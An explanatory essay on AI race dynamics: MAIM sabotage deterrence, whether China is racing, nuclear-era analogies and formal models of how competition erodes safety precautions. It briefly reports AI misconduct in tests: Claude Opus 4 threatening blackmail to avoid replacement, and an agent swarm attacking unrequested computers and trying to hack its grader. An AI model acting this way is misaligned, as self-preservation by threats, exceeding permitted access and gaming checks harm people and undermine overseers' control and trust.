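A side that learns it is about to lose can also attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this danger could deter states from trying to dominate others through AI, since they would expect rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Sabotage might begin with secret interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and then attacks on other targets. To limit escalation, states would explain these steps to each other in advance and build their data centres far from cities.

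Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to destroy a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

States would have to know how far their rivals had got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a government can count chips and data centres and still miss a better algorithm, as when DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials. If the United States saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistook this for a superintelligence project, it might attack needlessly. If it missed a real breakthrough, it might act too late. Each side might also attack first because it knew the other might attack on poor information. Spying could make matters worse, since a state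 can't easily tell whether a rival's spies want to measure its progress or steal its work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections and regular talks. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Most projections also have automated AI research taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM, but in making it they concede that a race without such arrangements could easily lead to war by mistake.

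It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack. Proponents of MAIM suggest fully automated AI research as an equivalent. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this as the latest point at which anyone could react. AI also takes over research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Claude already leads part of the AI research at Anthropic, and no particular percentage of automation would obviously justify bombing a data centre.

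Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. But a national power cut would be obvious, whereas a company can hand its research over to AI inside its own computers, where rivals may not see it. MIRI's essay adds that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

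Sabotage might not stop a project. A developer whose training run fails can restart it from a saved copy. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. *Refining MAIM* gives a first-hand account of war games in which the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed them down but never stopped them. To deter a determined rival, a state might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would raise the risk of a wider war.

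Another weakness, according to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, is that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because it could push developers away from the riskiest methods, force them to spend money on protection, and reveal which states refuse to back down.

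A delay could matter more than the critics think. If sabotage delays only the leader, by six months, it eliminates a six-month lead. If it slows both sides equally, the leader stays ahead, and the extra time makes the AI safer only if developers use it for safety work.

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of the attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence, and regard sabotage as self-defence, though the state under attack may not agree. They also warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

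Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. The more resilient AI industry that Frelinger and Mueller want would also give a rival less to gain by attacking. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable, so a state that protected its data centres too well might seem to be preparing to dominate the others.

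MIRI's essay proposes moving the red line to a much earlier point, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor these more easily than automated research. Governments could then act before anyone was close to superintelligence, but they would have to accept a delay in some of the benefits of advanced AI.

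## Is the rival racing, and would its victory be worse?

A government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI project, or to agree that neither side will build superintelligence, has to judge what the rival wants. In the American debate, the answer is premise 5: China is racing too, and its victory would be far worse than America's.

The argument for hurrying depends on both how hard China is racing and how much worse its victory would be than an American one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hurrying makes a disaster 5 percentage points more likely. If it also cuts the chance that China reaches superintelligence first from 30% to 20%, hurrying is worthwhile if the added harm of a Chinese victory over an American one is more than half the harm of the disaster. But if China is barely trying, and hurrying cuts its chance only from 5% to 4%, that added harm would have to be more than five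 times the harm of the disaster.

### The case that democracies must lead

In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued to a committee of the House of Representatives that AI systems reflect the societies that build them (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). He said AI from an authoritarian country will therefore be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its engineers would prefer.

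Anthropic had tested DeepSeek's R1 to support the point. An updated R1 refused to answer four of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. When Anthropic had R1 act as an online content moderator, it gave harsher ratings to posts that criticised governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States, for human rights violations. DeepSeek had also not published a policy on testing its models for dangerous abilities, though all the American frontier developers had.

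Clark also worried about accidents. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and learned from emails that an executive was about to replace it. In some runs, it threatened to reveal the executive's affair. Clark said of this kind of risk that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

Amodei developed the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He asked readers to imagine powerful AI as a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, and thought it might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Autocratic states might use such AI for repression. According to Semafor, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for a slower pace, but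 only in ways that would preserve the American lead. If Chinese projects got ahead, he expected them to take greater risks with alignment. Even if they avoided an accident, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

The Trump administration has put the point more bluntly, calling it "imperative" to win in its action plan of July 2025 (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). In June 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who helps to run AI policy, called a Chinese lead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he added that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump wrote the same month that "We are leading China, and all others". In early October he rejected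 calls to work with China on AI safety, while announcing a voluntary accord with American companies (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

Democrats in office had held similar views. Joe Biden's advisers privately told journalists that they calculated "every move, every risk" to keep China from getting there first, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

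Clark called winning "necessary but not sufficient" and asked Congress for export controls and government testing of models. Neither he nor Amodei concluded that developers should sacrifice safety to win. Someone can therefore accept that democracies must lead and still refuse to cut precautions.

### How much worse would a Chinese victory be?

The evidence that Chinese developers would be more careless is only modest. R1 refused fewer dangerous requests, but the two Claude models refused only about half of the same questions, and a developer can train a model to refuse more. Clark also told the committee that models from every major AI company behaved like the blackmailing Claude when tested.

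The accident that most alarmed Amodei in 2026 was an American one, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This is hard to reconcile with his remark, in the same essay, that American companies are "carefully preventing" the risks that Chinese projects would run.

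The political difference is much clearer. The Chinese Communist Party permits no organised opposition, censors the press and runs an extensive surveillance system. Americans can vote their government out and take it to court. If AI made a government more powerful without changing how it ruled, most people in democracies would have good reason to prefer an American lead.

But the first-mover argument is about a victory so complete that nobody can resist the winner, and such a victory might remove the checks that make the American government preferable. How much the two victories differ then depends on whether courts, elections and a free press would survive the winner's power, which nobody has tested. People in India or Brazil, who can vote in neither country, might see less difference than Americans do.

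The worse a Chinese victory seems to officials, the more danger they will accept to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. Officials who thought this way about AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of it. In the earlier model, their enmity would be close to 1, the level at which both sides rush.

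### What China plans and pays for

Americans most often cite the State Council's plan of July 2017, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 but set no date for superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, told officials to attach importance to developing what English translations call AGI. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include ordinary chatbots.

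The State Council's later "AI Plus" plan, from August 2025, is more specific. It sets targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices, at more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets suit a government that expects AI to make factories, hospitals and offices more productive. Ding thinks competition to put technology to use in this way decided earlier industrial revolutions.

Some Chinese companies want superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, whereas Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced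 1 trillion yuan (nearly $140 billion) of financing for the AI industry over five years, but this covers the whole supply chain, so it doesn't show how much will go to the most advanced models.

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. They would be unlikely to give away the means of building superintelligence if they believed that the first to build it would rule the world, but publishing makes sense if they want as many people as possible to use their models. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, describes two ways to win the AI race: reaching superintelligence first, or owning the models everyone else builds on. Leavy, who opposes a slowdown, thinks China already leads at the second, because people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

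Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. They also note that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race to superintelligence, since it repeatedly loosened its chip controls and let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

The public evidence fits Chinese companies that would like to build superintelligence, under a government that mainly wants widespread use of AI and independence from American suppliers, rather than a national programme to reach superintelligence first. There is some evidence for such a programme. Reuters reported that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, and some Chinese companies now keep their best models to themselves. A government could also keep a superintelligence project secret, though the project would need a great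 many chips, which China is short of.

### Offers to cooperate and the 2026 summits

China has also proposed international rules. Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

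Bessent's explanation is less generous. According to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (2026), he told a New York audience in June that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. He may be right about the motive. A country that is behind has reason to want everyone to slow down, even if it would speed up again once ahead. Partnerships with 28 countries also help Chinese companies find customers. But an agreement that serves China's interests may be easier to keep than one that depends on goodwill.

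Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Washington in September, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, compares the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" but notes that nobody had said which incidents would count. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

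The White House gave the talks a misleading name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", only because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and now uses "super intelligence" for all of it. In the Chinese version, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they are the "AI Dialogue". An American official who speaks of winning at "SI" may therefore not mean superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

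Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But at the meeting Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

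None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, but they are evidence against the claim that China refuses to discuss AI's dangers. At least in public, China's leader was more willing than his counterpart to accept common rules.

### Who tells the story of the race

The warning that talk of a race might itself be dangerous predates ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They argued that rhetoric alone could make countries feel insecure and less willing to talk, and make caution look like an obstacle. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) takes up their point and warns that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely.

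Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remained one. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many who tell this story benefit from it, through investment or lighter regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly among American companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way.

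A company's financial interest is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them false. Wu's speech shows that ambitions for superintelligence exist in China too. A Chinese developer a few months behind the frontier could still overtake the leader, whatever the Chinese government intended. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strongest against the claim that the Chinese state is trying to dominate the world through superintelligence, a claim for which American officials have offered little public evidence.

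In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it would mean for China to "lead". One country might have the best model while the other had more robots or better cyber defences. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China could attack American infrastructure and American systems could neither detect the attack nor repair the damage.

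Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing. The accusation is not quite fair, because Amodei considers both possibilities. Everyone is in danger if Chinese developers lose control of their AI, and democracies are in danger even if they keep control. Bauschard's question about the size and kind of lead is harder to answer, because Amodei names drones but doesn't explain how far ahead China would have to be for its drones to defeat a nuclear-armed country.

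### How belief in a race can start one

In a security dilemma, even governments that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race, because each can see what the other is building but not why.

In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and the weapons for each look the same. The first condition makes waiting dangerous, and the second prevents a peaceful government from showing that it is peaceful. Advanced AI may meet both. If the first-mover argument is right, the attacker's advantage is very large, and the same model can find security flaws in order to fix them or to exploit them.

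The argument can therefore create the situation it describes. In the earlier stag hunt, with enmity at 0.5, both sides will rush if speeches about winning convince each that its rival has less than a 22% chance of being careful, even though neither has changed its aims.

Something like this may have begun. American officials restrict chip exports because they fear a Chinese lead. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators expect tighter controls and think these will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Americans can then see this as evidence of a race. Rendall and colleagues think China is not racing to superintelligence now but might feel compelled to if the story becomes widely believed. The summits could weaken this loop, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new chip limits as a test of how long the thaw would last.

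### Capabilities and intentions

Supporters of racing can reply that China's capabilities matter more than its present aims. Governments lie, leaders change, and a country that now wants AI for its factories may later want it for conquest. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no state can ever be certain of another's intentions, so prudent states prepare for what their rivals could do.

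The Soviet atomic programme supports this reply. It was small for most of the war, but two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Stalin set up a special committee with sweeping powers to build a bomb. An American who assumed in 1944 that the Soviet effort would stay modest would have been badly wrong by 1946. However, Stalin's priorities changed because he saw the American bomb work, so the case also supports those who fear that one side's success in a sprint will cause the other to start racing.

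If China's aims could change within weeks, the United States has good reason to keep its own AI industry strong, protect its models from theft and watch for large new data centres. It has less reason to release models before testing them, because China would still need chips and time to take the lead after changing its aims. Intelligence agencies can also misjudge a rival's capabilities. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new "arms races"* (2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl discuss two cases in which Americans thought they were in a close race but were far ahead.

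### The German atomic bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, and had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it controlled.

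By the autumn of 1942, however, the German armaments minister, Albert Speer, had given up on building a bomb in time for use in the war, after physicists told him not to expect one for three or four years. At about the same time, the United States was setting up the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. The Germans continued with a small research programme and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

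In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to having an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project carried on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined because of the German threat, left the following month, apparently the only scientist to do so on grounds of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test.

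The Americans had reason to start, because in 1939 they couldn't know what Germany would decide, and a wrong guess might have meant a Nazi bomb. The more useful lesson is that the disappearance of the original rival made almost no difference to the project's pace. By the time the evidence changed, the project had its own momentum and another purpose, ending the war with Japan.

### The missile gap

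After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

The intelligence services disagreed widely about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later recalled that in August 1961 the head of the Strategic Air Command put the number at 1,000. In September, after studying photographs from the new Corona satellites, intelligence officials cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had about 40, an American lead of roughly ten to one.

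This mistake was about capabilities, which are supposed to be safer to judge than intentions, and missiles are much easier to photograph than algorithms. The corrected figures did not stop the American build-up, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev had sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for his weakness, and brought the two countries close to nuclear war. American superiority was one of several reasons his successors built more missiles, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

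## Mathematical models of how racing reduces precautions

American officials kept building missiles after learning in 1961 that they were far ahead. In the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, accurate knowledge of rivals can even make the race more dangerous. That model, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), allows any number of competitors and lets each choose how much safety to give up, whereas the earlier game had two competitors who could only be careful or rush.

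### How much safety to give up

In their model, n teams race to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. As before, a team values its own success at 1, a rival's at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity.

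When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal and the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, whereas skipping precautions seldom changes the outcome when µ is large.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, the chance that its best rival was ahead by less than ε.
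- Its own victory is worth s to it and a rival's is worth s(1 − e), so it gains the difference, es, whenever the cut turns a loss into a win.
- It already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. On average this costs it ε/n.

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is larger than en, every team takes full precautions. With µ = 1.5, e = 1 and two teams, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%.

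If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1). If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins with s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team. In both cases s cannot exceed 1. The table gives the risk of disaster at µ = 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
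| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

### Why knowing more can be worse

With two teams and e = 1, a team that knows its own capability c chooses a safety level of s = c/2. A weak team would probably lose if it were careful, so it has little to lose by taking risks. Those risks narrow the gap to a stronger rival, which then can't be as careful as it otherwise would be. Even the strongest possible team, with c = 1.5, chooses 0.75, the same level every team chose when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. Knowing its own capability therefore makes almost every team less careful and none more careful.

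When capabilities are public, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. Suppose e = 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win with a level just under 0.2, and would prefer that nearly 20% chance of success to losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3. To overtake it, the other team would have to drop all its precautions, which would make a disaster certain.

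With two teams, the average lead is 0.5, so the average risk is about half. It is 52% rather than 50% because risk cannot fall below zero when the leader is more than 1 ahead. With five teams, the average lead is only 0.25.

Lower enmity helps more when capabilities are public, which is why public knowledge is the safer case in the table's last row. If e falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can double its safety to 0.6, because the other team minds losing less. A team that knows only its own capability raises its safety by only a third, from c/2 to c/1.5. Even if it bore its rivals no ill will, it would worry that with more precautions it might lose to a weaker team that took even fewer. At e = 0 the formulas still give a 15% risk when each team knows only its own capability, and none when capabilities are public. With these numbers, public and private knowledge of capabilities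 are equally dangerous at an enmity of about 0.85.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the case without information was close to reality, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Independent testers now rank new models within days of release, so the case of public knowledge fits better, at least for released models. This doesn't imply that companies should become more secretive, because the teams in the model choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

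### A race that lasts for months

In Armstrong's model, the race ends in an instant and only the winner can cause a disaster. In Gan's model, the danger is spread over the whole transition to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each developer decides what share of its compute to use for making its AI more capable, with 5% going to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI system less dangerous, so a developer that slows down knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability.

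Competition discourages slowing down in two ways. First, a catastrophe at one developer destroys the business of all of them, but each counts only its own loss. Second, a developer that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year head start over two rivals that are level with each other raises a developer's chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

Gan adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole transition to get the cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H). A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers H by at least

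Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly loss from waiting, κ (kappa) measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the sum is 0.0825. The loss from waiting contributes 0.0025, ignoring the other developers' losses adds 0.005, and the contest for the prize adds 0.075. A rule that set the same pace for all three developers would require a reduction of only 0.0025, because it would count everyone's losses and one of the three would get the prize anyway.

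| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of transition | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and then chose κ to make the model give that result. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how dangerous a race would be. It is more useful for comparing a race with a common rule, though that comparison also depends on the assumed danger. If a race carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller improvement.

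The common rule is also so strict that capability research, at 0.06% of compute, nearly stops and advances only because total compute keeps growing. Yet Gan chose this rule to maximise the developers' joint profits, without counting harm to anyone else, so with these numbers even three entirely selfish companies would want it if it bound all of them.

In the model, slowing down helps only because safety research progresses in the meantime. If it made no progress, delay would prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. Racing also offsets part of the benefit of more safety research. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the racing developers feel safer and spend 75% on capability research instead of 50%. The risk falls only to 54%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety share.

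In theory, open publication could replace a common rule. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would know that its research moved everyone closer to danger. Gan finds that developers would then slow to the pace that the common rule would set. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would have access to the published discoveries.

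### When competitors can respond to each other

In Gan's model, developers choose one research share for the whole transition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety measures improve at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. While the more advanced firm is ahead of those measures, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid this risk by "pacing", or advancing no faster than safety does.

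Each unit of progress raises a firm's profits at a rate α (alpha) and lowers its rival's at a rate β (beta). If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Pacing cannot last when the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate, is below this figure. If the rival races regardless, a firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)α when it also races than when it paces. When the danger is above this higher figure, it is not worthwhile for both firms to race forever. Between the two figures, either racing or pacing can last.

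With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two figures are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, the firms' situation resembles the earlier stag hunt. Evenly matched firms would each be 16% better off if both paced, but a firm slightly ahead of a rival that keeps racing loses about 1.5% if it slows down until the rival catches up.

Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but not in Tan's suicide region. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can wait for each other, and each knows that cheating would make the other race.

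That threat works only if the rival discovers the cheating. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, as METR did at Anthropic, could shorten the delay.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals made a race more dangerous, because the teams in their model could use it only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information makes a race safer because firms can make their own restraint depend on their rival's. Real companies can use information in both ways, so publishing test scores might speed up a race if no company intended to slow down, or help sustain an agreement if there was one.

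Monitoring can also make firms less willing to stop first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops developing cannot start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, and the danger eventually outweighs the profits from going further, the race ends. If firms find out only after a long delay, both may continue until disaster is certain. But finding out quickly also gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first. If each thinks it likely enough that its rival would never stop, neither will stop, even if both would like to.

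### Two competitors or ten

In Armstrong's model, adding teams always raises the risk when all capabilities are public or when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. When each team knows only its own capability, the effect depends on µ. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 33% to 58%. At µ = 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take chances at that value of µ, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

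Gan finds a 53% risk with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. As the number of developers grows, each takes a smaller share of the total loss into account and has more rivals from whom it could win the prize. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of that total on speed.

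When the number of firms exceeds a threshold, they race to build AGI even though each expects that reaching it will do the firm more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe caused by a rival would also harm firms that stayed out of the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the threshold, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can afford more work on both speed and safety, but above the threshold it makes AGI more dangerous.

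One of the three economists had earlier published a model with the opposite result. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that the danger is greatest with two competitors and that adding more makes them less reckless. The least careful competitor determines the danger for everyone, so the others gain no safety by being more careful, and all choose the same level of risk. A competitor considering slightly more risk weighs the added danger against its better chance of winning. The added risk of its own death is the same however many rivals it has, but a small advantage is less likely to bring victory against nine rivals than against one.

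With linear risk, Polborn gives the probability of catastrophe as

1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)]

Here π is the value of winning compared with the harm of a catastrophe, and α measures how much a small advantage improves the odds of winning. For π = 0.1 and α = 30, the formula gives 42% with two competitors, 32% with five and 21% with ten. These figures assume that the competitors settle on the safest outcome that none of them wants to depart from. If each expects the others to be as reckless as possible, they all will be, however many there are.

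The two models give different results because adding firms takes money away from safety in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, while adding rivals makes each act of recklessness less rewarding in Polborn's. Both effects could operate at once. For policy, it matters whether the competitors are companies or countries. Merging American companies might reduce the danger among them but still leave a race between two countries, which is Polborn's worst case.

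### If one developer holds back

A company that wants to be careful also has to guess how its rivals will react. In Gan's model, if one of three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Rivals can speed up after a small act of restraint if the prize is small compared with the rest of their business. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as UChicago Harris describes it, rivals respond to a believable promise of caution by slowing down, and all of them can end up better off.

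Both models therefore give a careful company some influence, but only if its rivals believe it will be careful. By that logic, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could also make private developers more cautious, as the Harris economists suggest. None of this supports the idea that one company's restraint is useless because the others will carry on. But in Gan's numbers, a company that slows down almost completely still faces a 57% risk of being destroyed by another company's accident.

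### One prize and a known danger

These models represent the first-mover argument as the reward for coming first. If winning brings a decisive strategic advantage, e is close to 1 and a small head start may be worth almost any risk. If a lead lasts only weeks, as it did among the American companies in 2026, the reward is smaller. In Gan's scenario, halving κ lowers the risk from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the risk to 81%. Developers act on the prize they expect, so believing in a single prize would affect their precautions in the same way whether or not the belief is true.

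Developers could also agree to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such an agreement to Armstrong's model and finds conditions under which firms would join it and take full precautions. When capabilities are public, firms are often more willing to join late in the race than early. In Armstrong's simplest case, with two teams, e = 1 and no information, having the winner hand over a fifth of its prize would eliminate the 25% risk. Like Tan's proposal to share the prize, the agreement works only if the winner keeps its promise.

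*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) replaces the single prize with a larger market share for whoever releases first. Each of two firms can release its product now or test it for longer. A large first-mover advantage may push both into releasing too early. But if tests reveal little and the two products probably share the same flaws, each firm may prefer to wait and learn from the other's mistakes. Both can then release later than is best for them jointly. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw a bad product after it has done harm, which is a much better fit for a faulty chatbot than for an AI that has escaped control.

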